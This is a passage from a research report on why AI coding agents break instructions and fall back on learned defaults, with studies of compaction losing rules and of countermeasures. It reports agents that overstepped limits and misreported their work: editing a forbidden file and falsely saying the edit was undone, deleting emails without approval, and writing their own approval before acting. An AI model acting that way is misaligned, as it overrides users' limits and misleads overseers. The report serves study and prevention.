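| Adds a library and updates `pnpm-lock.yaml` | Followed |
| Adds a library and creates `package-lock.json` | Broken |
| Adds a library and updates `pnpm-lock.yaml`, leaving an old `package-lock.json` untouched | Followed |
| Corrects a typing error in the project's description | Not applicable |
| Adds a library but changes neither lock file | Unclear, so someone should read the command history |

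A check that only looks for `package-lock.json` in the finished project will get the third row wrong. One that returns only true or false will probably count the fourth row as obedience. Even a good check misses an agent that runs npm, notices the error, deletes the file and runs pnpm. A team that wants to count slips, including those the agent corrects, also needs the command history.

### Always or never

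Agents followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions (54.4 per cent) in every applicable commit, 171 (8.3 per cent) in only some, and 766 (37.3 per cent) in none.

If agents break instructions through occasional slips, they should follow the same instruction in some commits and break it in others. With a random 40 per cent chance of breaking an instruction in each applicable commit, 72 per cent of instructions with exactly three such commits would have a mixed record, and the share would be higher with more commits. Only 12.7 per cent of the 1,144 instructions with three or more applicable commits had a mixed record, as did 13.8 per cent of the 819 with five or more.

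The failures are therefore concentrated in particular instructions. This would happen if a strong default outweighed the same instruction every time, but also if the agent always misread the same rule, the task made a rule impossible to follow, or the scaffolding never loaded the instruction file.

Some instructions with perfect records probably had too few commits to reveal an agent's occasional slips. The median instruction had only three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had exactly one, which cannot produce a mixed record. An agent that breaks a rule 5 per cent of the time has an 86 per cent chance of following it in all three of three commits.

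A more serious problem is that a faulty check can produce an all-or-nothing record, because it tends to give the same wrong result every time. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that only 67 (71.3 per cent) correctly checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was to treat an example as the rule. If a context file recommends descriptive file names and gives `user_service.py` as an example, a script might require a file with exactly that name, and nearly every commit would fail. If the same share of checks were faulty across all 2,053 instructions, about 590 instructions would be affected. That is a large number compared with the 766 that agents apparently never followed, though it is unclear how many of the faulty scripts were too strict.

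Other errors make agents look more obedient than they are. When given a commit with no relevant files, 62.3 per cent of the accepted scripts returned "true". Filtering by file type removes many of these cases, but a rule about one Python module is still checked against a commit that changes a different one. Voria and colleagues therefore call their non-compliance figure a lower bound. That seems too confident, because overly strict scripts raise the figure, and the researchers say they cannot estimate the net effect.

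The scripts also check the final state of each file, without a record of which lines the agent changed. If a file already contained a badly named function, every later commit to that file may count against the agent.

The choice of commits can also bias the result. The dataset identifies many of Claude Code's commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. Zarzycki found that 7.5 per cent of projects with rules on commit messages prohibit such lines. If Claude Code obeys the prohibition, its commit may never enter the dataset, so the rule will appear to fail every time. Few instructions affect the sample in this way, but anyone who builds a similar check should make sure that obeying the rule doesn't exclude a commit.

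### What the commit study leaves open

The check on commits only partly answers the four questions for confirming an override. Voria and colleagues reconstructed which version of a context file was in the project, but not the text the model received. A file can be in the project without reaching the model. According to Zarzycki, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files only since 18 September 2026. Before then, a project that kept its rules there needed a CLAUDE.md file that pointed to them, or some other way of passing them to the model.

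There is also no baseline of what the agents do without instructions. Many projects ask for things that an agent would do anyway, so the 54.4 per cent overstates how much the files change what agents do. Nobody checked whether the wrong outputs matched the agents' defaults, so the 37.3 per cent is not an override rate.

Voria and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes in which 36 per cent of agents' test commits added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components in a test, compared with 26 per cent of other test commits. A rule that encourages mocks follows this tendency and a rule against them opposes it, so the same compliance rate would mean different things for the two rules.

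Comparisons between kinds of rule and between agents are weaker still. Agents followed rules about testing at an average rate of 49.2 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for rules about implementation. This was the only difference between categories that held up when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Copilot's average was 66.0 per cent and Claude Code's was 52.2 per cent, but the two agents worked in different projects with different rules, so the difference is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

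Each rule that an agent appears never to follow is worth investigating, because the check may be faulty. Reading the check script and two or three of the failing commits should expose most faulty checks. If the failure is real, the team can rerun the agent with and without the instruction to see whether a default explains it.

### Library versions as dated defaults

Some of the clearest conflicts between default and instruction involve software libraries, because release notes often record exactly what changed and when. A program uses a library through its *API*, the functions and arguments the library offers. When developers rename a function or change an argument, a model may keep writing the old call. Some library developers now expect this, and Zarzycki found 44 projects in which Next.js, a framework for building websites, had added a warning to the context file that the Next.js API may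 differ from the model's training data.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested how models respond when given the new specification. They collected 270 changes to eight popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, and chose 11 models whose training data ended before then. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o mini. For each change, the models had to write an example that used the changed function.

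One prompt contained only a description of the change, and another added the official documentation. A language model judged whether each answer made at least some use of the change, and the researchers then ran the answers that did. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

| Type of change | Number | Used the change, description only / with documentation | Ran without error, among those that used it |
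|---|---|---|---|
| Library drops or discourages an old function | 45 | 59% / 95% | 46% / 77% |
| Function or its arguments change | 128 | 77% / 87% | 44% / 58% |
| Library adds a new function | 97 | 88% / 97% | 38% / 64% |
| Average of the three | | 75% / 93% | 43% / 66% |

Documentation helped a lot, which suggests that many failures with the short description came from missing information. The remaining failures are more relevant to overrides because the model had been given the specification. Ashik and colleagues classified these failures from the results of their best prompt, which also asked the model to reason first and then check its code.

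Under that prompt, 195 of 2,970 answers (6.6 per cent) did not use the change properly. Of those 195, 16.4 per cent used only the old call and another 12.3 per cent mixed old and new. These two groups are the clearest candidates for overrides and make up about 1.9 per cent of all answers.

The largest group, at 42.1 per cent, is "omissions", in which the model ignored the change. Some of these look like overrides too. When asked for an example of `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in 2024, GPT-4o mini called the older `numpy.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. If every omission were an override, the rate would be about 4.6 per cent.

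Both estimates are rough. The automatic judge's labels differed from human labels on 8.6 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers, more than the 6.6 per cent it counted as failures. The models are also old and mostly small, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

Models had the most trouble with changed arguments, and in 43.4 per cent of those failures they used the right function but ignored the change. Research on human slips predicts this, because capture errors are most likely when the intended action closely resembles the usual one. But a changed argument is also a small detail that a model could miss for other reasons, so the result only modestly supports the prediction.

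Most of the code that failed to run did not fail because the model reverted to its learned defaults. Under the best prompt, code failed to run 781 times, and 47.9 per cent of those failures had nothing to do with the change. In another case, GPT-4o mini chose the correct new function but misspelled an unfamiliar option name, writing "genz-malek" instead of "genz-malik".

### Not knowing the new version, or reverting from it

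A model that writes an outdated call may never have learned the new one. In Reason's terms, that would be a knowledge-based mistake, and documentation should correct it. If the model knows the new call and writes the old one anyway, documentation may help much less.

In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the problem of missing knowledge by testing library versions that most of their models had probably seen in training. Each of the 328 problems named a version, usually one from 2021 to 2023, and hidden tests ran the model's code with that version installed. The best models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48 to 51 per cent.

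One problem required a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn, with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote `bw=1.5`, but that version had replaced `bw` with the arguments `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

This looks like a reversion, but a model may have seen a version in training without learning much about it. Models did worst on problems about newly added features, solving 25 to 50 per cent of them, compared with 55 to 65 per cent when a function's behaviour had changed. A new feature often has no old call for the model to fall back on, so missing knowledge probably explains many of these failures. Documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5 to 58.5 per cent, even though the search found only about half of the relevant pages.

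Feeding back the error from a failed test helped more, raising GPT-4.1 mini's score from 44 to 68 per cent. That gain doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because an error message can supply the missing fact. In the seaborn problem, the message named the two arguments to use.

A later benchmark, VersiBCB, requires code that works with a whole set of package versions at once. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini solved 27.8 per cent of VersiBCB's code-writing tasks and DeepSeek V3 23.9 per cent. These scores are lower than those on GitChameleon 2.0, but they do not show a trend because the tasks are different and the models are no newer.

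VersiBCB measures the preference for older calls more directly. It scored Llama 3.1 8B on 82 tasks, once allowing deprecated calls that still work (those that a library's developers advise against) and once disallowing them. The model solved 25 tasks when these calls were allowed and 18 when they were not, so 7 of its 25 working answers relied on a deprecated call. When the task was to update existing code, 18 of 53 working answers did, though the model may have copied those calls from the old code in the prompt. A deprecated call that still works does not contradict a request to write for that version, so these results show a preference for older calls, not how often the model overrides instructions.

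None of these studies asked the models what they knew about each change. For a single case, such as the seaborn chart, an investigator can do so with a few extra prompts:

| Prompt | If the model doesn't know the new version | If it knows the new version but reverts |
|---|---|---|
| Which arguments set the bandwidth in seaborn 0.13.0? | Wrong or inconsistent answers | Right answers |
| Draw the chart, with no version named | Usually `bw` | Usually `bw` |
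| Draw the chart in seaborn 0.13.0 | Usually `bw` | `bw` in some or all runs |
| Draw the chart in seaborn 0.13.0, with the documentation | Mostly correct | `bw` persists in some runs |

The first row is the most useful, but each prompt should go into a fresh session. Otherwise the question about arguments may cue the model to the change and prevent the error the investigator is trying to measure.

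### Failures that users reported

For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issue reports on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 failures that caused or risked harm during ordinary use. The most common type, with 221 cases, was violating an explicit constraint or instruction. Like Norman's collection of slips, the reports cannot show how often such failures happen. Hasan and Biswas also counted violations whether or not the wrong action matched a default, so not all 221 cases are overrides.

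In one report from September 2025, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited an existing configuration file, the system failed to start, and the agent then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. Editing existing files is a normal part of programming, so this may well be an override. But the agent could also have reasoned that a configuration file isn't code, or that the new feature needed a configuration change. If it had written down the first reason before acting, the error would be a mistake, while the second would make it a violation, possibly one that the instruction made unavoidable. The published excerpt contains no such reasoning, so the best label is "possible override, type undetermined".

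The same agent added a popular library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it worked in the project's environment, and the live system crashed. No instruction in the excerpt ruled out the library, so this was an ordinary mistake. It was probably a strong-but-wrong error, in which the agent made a choice that suits most projects but not this one.

In another case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The report mentions no instruction about price or size, so there was nothing explicit to override. The agent didn't account for what "development" usually implies, much as the chat assistants didn't account for the car in the car-wash question. Someone would have to repeat the request and see what the model usually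 picks before calling the expensive database a learned default.

Hasan and Biswas put 89 cases in a category called "contextual forgetting", which covers more than lapses of memory. In their example, an agent relied on a documentation file that was eight days out of date and tried to overwrite a working production system. This was a lapse of memory only if the agent had read about the current system earlier in the session and that text had since dropped out of its context. If it had only seen the old file, its mistake was to follow outdated information, and preserving more of the session's history would not have helped.

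## Keeping instructions from being lost in long sessions

A coding agent can follow a rule for hours and then break it, even though the rule hasn't changed. The rule may still be in the model's context but have less influence than before. Or the scaffolding may have removed it from the context, in which case the failure is a lapse.

Someone who leaves home without the letter they meant to post doesn't notice that anything is missing. Telling them to be more careful doesn't help much, because they can only be careful about an intention they still remember. Propping the letter against the front door works better. External memory of this kind has to outlast the person's own memory and be in view when they need it. A shopping list left on the kitchen table meets only the first condition. A notice of the vehicle's height beside the steering wheel would have met both for the Welsh bus driver who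 forgot he was driving a double-decker.

If agents' lapses are like people's, storing instructions separately and restoring them should work much better than asking a model to be more careful about what it keeps. Several studies from 2026 make it possible to test this.

### Telling lost influence from deletion

If a team has not kept the text behind the failing action, the pattern of failures gives weaker clues.

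| Evidence | Rule still in the context | Rule deleted |
|---|---|---|
| When failures start | At scattered points, often early | Soon after the scaffolding shortens the history |
| What the agent does afterwards | Follows the rule some of the time | Acts about as it would if nobody had stated the rule |

### A rule that stays in the context

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how well agents follow a rule that the scaffolding loads at the start of a session. The rule, given to Claude Code in a context file, was to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two web projects, with three Claude models from early 2026, and used a program to check 16,050 functions for the comment. Without a context file, the agents wrote it in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence was good evidence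 that the instruction had worked.

McMillan varied four file features that people often blame when agents ignore a rule. The table shows results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main model.

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three-quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% |
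| Layout | One file, a second file added, two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of the four factors had a detectable effect. The data favoured "no effect" by roughly 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and layout, the study found no difference, but it could have missed one smaller than about six percentage points.

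The result for contradictions is surprising because the second file said "Do not add non-documentation comments inside function bodies," though it did not mention the marker by name, and McMillan notes that a more direct contradiction might have had an effect. The files were also short compared with a long session, since 250 lines is only two or three thousand tokens.

What did matter was how much code the agent had already written. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6 per cent:

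odds after n further functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

Over 15 functions, the odds of compliance fall to 42 per cent of their starting value (0.944¹⁵). An agent that complied 80 per cent of the time at first (odds of 4 to 1) would end up complying about 63 per cent of the time (odds of about 1.7 to 1).

The actual decline was much more uneven than this formula suggests. The same calculation gives very different results for each of the three longer tasks.

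| Task | Change in the odds per function | Compliance after 15 further functions, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | × 0.944 | 63% |
| Adding a login system | × 1.005, no detectable trend | 81% |
| Reworking a sidebar | × 0.955 | 67% |
| Building an analytics dashboard | × 0.831 | 20% |

Much of the drop also came early. In sessions with at least one omission, the agent typically first left out the comment at its fourth function. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files (reusable parts of a page) fell from 98 per cent in the first three functions to 14 per cent from the sixteenth on, but it stayed high in files that define whole pages. McMillan noticed the decline only while examining the data, so a new study is needed to confirm it.

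After their first omission, agents still added the required comment to 55 per cent of later functions. Agents never write it unprompted, so they had probably not lost the rule. They could also have been copying the comment from functions they had already marked. Copying might also explain the decline, because each unmarked function is an example of leaving the comment out. McMillan did not test either explanation. Voria and colleagues would have missed this pattern in their checks of real commits, because they judged each commit as a whole.

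Restating the rule helped only a little. In sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, 72 per cent of functions had the comment, compared with 63 per cent in other sessions.

An instruction's influence can fall much further when the context is long. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put an instruction such as "use metric, not imperial" at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens. They then asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between a response that followed the instruction and one that broke it. It chose correctly in 59 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the type of history, compared with 46 to 51 per cent without the instruction. When the instruction came at the end of a short summary, just before the question, the model chose correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. That version changed both the length of the context and the position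 of the instruction, so either could account for the improvement.

### How compaction works

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a session nears that limit, the agent program usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history, and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent programs typically compact when the window is 90 to 95 per cent full.

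Which instructions are at risk depends on what is kept when the session is summarized. *RECAP* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes a handoff note for "another agent that will resume the original task", and the scaffolding keeps the user's original request word for word, along with the latest step. This prevents the loss of any rule in the original request, but a rule that the user added an hour later can still be lost. In the set-up that Salle and colleagues tested, the summary replaces the original request too.

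Long sessions go through compaction many times. As *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains, each summary is the agent's only record of the text it replaced, and also the input to the next summary:

new summary = summarise(previous summary, everything since then)

If a summary omits a rule, the rule stays lost unless somebody restates it or the agent finds it in a file. If each rule had an independent 81 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, about 53 per cent of the rules would remain after three.

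### Which instructions disappear

Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions of people working with a coding agent and used a language model to extract the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. Another model call, used as a judge, found that the next summary still conveyed 81 per cent of them. A stricter judge from a different company found 75.5 per cent.

Summaries omitted only 6.2 per cent of requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8 per cent of limits on what the agent could change. The two higher rates are based on small samples (14 of 39 for instructions about how to work).

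Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without the instruction to leave a certain folder alone, so the summary may omit it. The agent can also recover many requirements from the files it has already written, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

This also makes the loss hard to notice in ordinary tests. When Salle and colleagues forced compaction at different points, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed on tasks with a fixed goal. But one of those tasks, rebuilding an existing program from scratch, came with three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt included a request for constraints that should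 persist.

This loss is slower than it would be if each summary dropped rules independently at the first summary's rate, which would leave almost none by the tenth. A rule that survives once is apparently more likely to survive again. Part of the rise may also come from the mix of models, because the GPT models went through more compactions and lost more rules each time. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

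Wang and colleagues found much lower retention on CONPACT, their test set. They wrote 15 constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted each at the start of long histories from chat, tool use and online research. On average, the compaction methods they tested retained 17 per cent of the constraints.

| Model and prompt for the summary | Tool use | Research | Chat |
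|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17 per cent average includes two methods that cut text without summarising it and kept almost no constraints. Without them, the average is about 23 per cent. The chat histories are also artificial, since each joins an average of 128 separate conversations. A summary could reasonably leave out a preference from the first of them.

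Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real bug reports and feature requests, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent, still far below the 81 per cent in the recorded sessions. The two studies used different models to write the summaries, and many of the constraints in the recorded sessions were requirements about what to build, which summaries usually keep. Most of the summarising models kept more of the constraints that came near the end of the history, and retention on the tool-use histories reached about 90 per cent when the history was only 10,000 tokens long.

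### When a missing rule changes what the agent does

Losing a rule may do no harm, since the agent may never need it or may do the right thing anyway. In the recorded sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents broke 7 of the 24 that did become relevant (29 per cent), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the program-rebuilding task, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before any compaction, so a lost rule cannot explain those violations.

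Controlled experiments show a much larger effect. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated office and engineering tasks in which a forbidden action became available partway through. In one task, the agent was restoring a faulty online service and had to wait for the release owner's approval before switching to an older version. The researchers compared three versions of the context on four such tasks, with 100 runs of each.

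| Context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that keeps the constraints | 0% |
| Summary that omits the constraints | 87% |

Shortening the history was therefore harmless as long as the summary kept the constraints. The researchers wrote the omission into the experiment and chose four tasks on which it had large effects, so the 87 per cent is not an estimate of how often compaction causes trouble. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the rate was 62 per cent. In an earlier part, with six other tasks, agents took the forbidden action in 9 per cent of runs even when the rule was visible.

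Losing a rule matters more when the model wouldn't follow it by default. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules. Some were arbitrary company policies, and others were close to what models do anyway, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number. No model broke a rule while the full history was in the context. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company policies but by only 6 for the rules that matched the models' training. An instruction to use pnpm is like the company policies, because an agent that loses it will probably go back to npm.

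In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, told the agent program OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox (Fortune, 2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says this happened because compaction lost Yue's instruction.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar task with gpt-oss-120b and 460 test emails. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. They did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, so these percentages are less precise than the number of sessions suggests.

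### Asking for care or storing the rules

Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the summarising model's general prompt telling it to preserve constraints, then tested it on the chat histories. Retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 per cent with gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent with a Qwen3 model. This is a real gain, but most of the constraints were still lost.

They then tried keeping the user's lasting constraints in a separate list. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any such constraint to the list. The scaffolding attaches the whole list to the summary after every compaction, so the listed constraints are kept even if the summarising model omits them.

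| Type of history | Constraints kept, summary alone / with list | Correct choices, summary alone / with list |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% / 93.7% | 54.4% / 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% / 95.1% | 53.7% / 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% / 90.3% | 53.9% / 93.4% |

Guessing between the two responses would score 50 per cent, so the summaries alone helped little. The list brought the scores within about two points of the model's scores when the researchers placed the constraint after the summary themselves. The extra processing took between 0.03 and 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history, depending mostly on how many messages the user had written.

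Chen tested a simpler version, *pinning*, in which the scaffolding keeps the exact wording of each rule and inserts it again after every compaction.

| Context | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| Rule given, then compaction | 30% |
| Rule given, then compaction, with the rule pinned | 0% |

The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history. It did not make the agents overcautious, as they still completed 99 per cent of the actions the rules allowed. Pinning also worked when the relevant rule was among 15 irrelevant ones. Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, which probably raised the 30 per cent figure. In a separate test, violations fell from 28 to 7 per cent when the summary limit was raised from 15 words to 300.

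These results support the prediction from human lapses fairly well. A stored copy of an instruction also has to return to the context without the agent fetching it, like the letter against the door. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. Task scores did not improve, and on one test GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not measure whether the agent followed rules, but saving instructions to a file may not help with that either, because an agent that forgets an instruction may also forget to open the file.

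Many agent programs leave the *system message*, a block of standing text, out of compaction, which makes it a suitable place for such rules. When Chen put a policy there, violations did not rise. They rose by 50 points when the policy came in a user's message and by 33 points when it came from a tool's output. A team that relies on a context file should find out whether its agent program reloads the file after compaction or relies on the summary to preserve it.

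Changing the model that writes the summaries can also help. In a small comparison, Chen had three models write summaries and the same three act on them. The three acting models broke rules in 7 to 13 per cent of runs with GLM-5.1's summaries, and in 33 to 93 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 53 per cent of runs with DeepSeek's summaries, so testing only the acting model could make it look safer than it is.

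### Choosing and checking the stored rules

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone benefit most from being stored, especially when the agent would do something else by default. Product requirements benefit less, because summaries usually include them and the code often records them.

Chen's method needs a rule that somebody can quote, such as "Use pnpm, never npm." If the user has shown a preference only by repeatedly correcting the agent, someone has to write it down before the method can use it. The procedure Wang and colleagues used for their list adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but a team would also need a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn. Otherwise "don't delete anything until I confirm" could keep blocking the agent after the user has confirmed.

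A program can check that every model call includes the stored text, which is easy to run and catches faults in the scaffolding. To test whether storing the rule changes what the agent does, a team can lower the compaction limit in a test project, give the agent the pnpm rule, and let the history grow until the scaffolding replaces it with a summary. The next request should need a new library. The team then runs the agent many times from that point, with and without the stored rule, and counts the npm commands. It should repeat this with a dozen or more separate summaries, since only some of them may keep the rule.

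Storing an instruction does not help when an agent breaks it despite having it in context. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13 in 100. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked the user for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time.

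## Wording, reminders and training as countermeasures

Even when a rule survives compaction, the model can still follow its default instead. Several remedies leave the decision to the model but try to influence it by giving the instruction more weight or the default less. Most of them change only the prompt, one changes how the program picks tokens, and the most expensive change the model's weights. Safety engineers have tried equivalents of nearly all of these on people, and their results provide predictions to test on models.

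### Asking for care

Telling people to be more careful is the easiest remedy for slips, but specialists expect the least from it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity that studies drug errors, ranks forcing functions as the strongest remedy and puts such advice near the bottom. The ranking rests more on engineering judgement than on trials, but its reasoning is plausible. Slips happen when people's attention is elsewhere, and a general request for care doesn't tell them when to pay attention.

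The car-wash question gives a small test of this on a model. Jo tried a prompt that cast Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an expert adviser. The prompt, printed in the follow-up study, includes the line "Always think through problems carefully and consider all relevant factors." The model took longer to answer but recommended driving, the correct choice, in none of 20 runs, the same as with no prompt.

Warnings work better when they name the kind of error. Jang and colleagues wrote three hints for Qwen3-32B, based on the three patterns they had seen in its reasoning. The hints told the model that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the problem as written. The table shows plain accuracy.

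| Prompt | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Hint 1 | 42.7% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| Hint 2 | 37.5% | 73.5% | 37.0% | 85.0% |
| Hint 3 | 36.0% | 69.9% | 32.0% | 87.0% |

All three hints improved accuracy on the altered problems with little loss on the originals, though the margins of error on the altered sets are about six to eight points either way. Even with the best hint, the model solved fewer than half of the altered problems.

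A warning to read literally can also do harm. When Yan and colleagues added one to their school problems, accuracy rose by about 5 points on average on the altered versions but fell by about 3 on the originals. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered problems but dropped from 81.9 to 44.4 per cent on the originals. Models had become too strict about wording. For instance, they responded to a question about whether a game was fair by disputing the definition of fairness, and gave no answer. A team that adds such a warning should therefore rerun its ordinary tasks as well as the ones that were failing.

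### Cues at the point of choice

A reminder works better on people if it appears at the point where the intended action differs from the routine. Chung and Byrne (2008), in *Cue Effectiveness in Mitigating Postcompletion Errors in a Routine Procedural Task*, used a computer task whose last step people tend to forget, much as they forget to take the original out of a photocopier. A conspicuous cue that pointed to the step just when it was due eliminated the error, while weaker cues were much less effective.

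For an agent, the equivalent is to add the rule to the context shortly before the choice it governs. *Decision Context* (2026), a study of how to store behavioural rules for agents, notes that this is sometimes the only way to apply a rule. For example, if refunds above a certain amount need approval, nobody can tell whether the rule applies until a tool returns the amount. The paper recommends searching the stored rules again as the agent gathers information, and adding any newly relevant ones between tool calls. It also warns that adding a rule where it doesn't apply can spoil an output that needed no change.

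Some evidence suggests that a late reminder helps. In the inbox experiment, repeating the user's instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half. But the repetition made the instruction both more frequent and more recent. A test of timing alone would give the agent the same instruction once, either at the start of the session or just before it installs a library.

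Text near the choice can also cue the wrong action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no detectable benefit, changing the log-probability of a repeat by +0.07 (interval −0.07 to +0.21). Replacing the exact text of the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong lowered it by 13.22, making a repeat about 550,000 times less likely. Shortening the error message made hardly any difference, so the effect came from removing the call that the model could copy.

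Norman would have called this data-driven activation. It is probably not an override, since the repeated call came from the context and not from training, but the remedy may also work for overrides. If a project's setup guide is full of `npm install`, editing the guide could help more than adding another instruction to use pnpm.

### Making the unusual case look unusual

Many hospitals capitalize the letters that differ between easily confused drug names, such as hydrOXYzine and hydrALAZINE. This has reduced errors in some laboratory tests, but *Tall Man Lettering and Potential Prescription Errors* (Zhong, Feinstein and colleagues, 2016) found no measurable effect over nine years in 42 American children's hospitals. The evidence that marking unusual cases helps people is therefore weaker than one might expect.

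Yan and colleagues tried something similar with nine models. In one condition, the prompt included the original problem and its solution as an example, so that the model could see what had changed. In another, it included one or five other altered problems with their solutions, to signal that such problems need care. The gain for the warning alone is based on the same nine models' published scores.

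| Added to the prompt | Average gain on altered problems |
|---|---|
| Warning to read literally | 7.9 points |
| The original problem and its solution | 5.2 points |
| The original problem, its solution and the warning | 12.5 points |
| One other altered problem, solved | 3.8 points |
| Five other altered problems, solved | 10.3 points |

Showing the original problem helped less than the warning did, contrary to the human-error account. The two together helped more than either alone. Every model still scored more than 30 points below its accuracy on the original problems, whichever addition it received.

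A closely matched example helped more. The nine models were right on about 9 per cent of altered problems that have no solution. One worked example of another unsolvable problem raised this by 13.6 points on average, and the example plus the warning raised it by 27.3. GPT-4.5 went from 13 to 58 per cent, while DeepSeek R1 reached only 11. Some of this gain may be imitation, because an example that ends in "no solution" makes that answer more likely for any problem. Giving the same example before solvable problems and counting how often the models wrongly answer "no solution" would test this.

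The matched example suggests stating the usual case, the difference and the right response together in a context file: "Most projects like this one use npm. This one uses pnpm, and here is the command." A line such as "This project has unusual conventions" is closer to the general warning. Mentioning npm may have its own drawback, however.

### Naming the wanted action

People often phrase their instructions to models as prohibitions. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), which analyses prompts in program code, reports that about 31 per cent of them contain at least one negative instruction.

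Research on habits suggests that plans work poorly when worded as prohibitions. In *Planning What Not to Eat* (Adriaanse, van Oosten and colleagues, 2011), people planned either to replace an unhealthy snack or simply not to eat it. Plans such as "if I am bored, I will not eat chocolate" brought the snack to mind more readily and could lead people to eat more of it than those who had planned a replacement.

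Rana found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, where banning a word sometimes raised its probability. In 1,004 prompts, the word had a probability below 0.2 before the ban. The model's most probable answer broke the ban in 62 of these, and in those cases the ban had raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. Telling an agent not to do something it rarely does may therefore be worse than giving no instruction. Rana suggests writing the instruction without the banned word but did not test this.

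Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short questions to answer in a required number of words and changed only how the prompt expressed that requirement. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the latter with reasoning off.

| Wording | Answers with exactly the right number of words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
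| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
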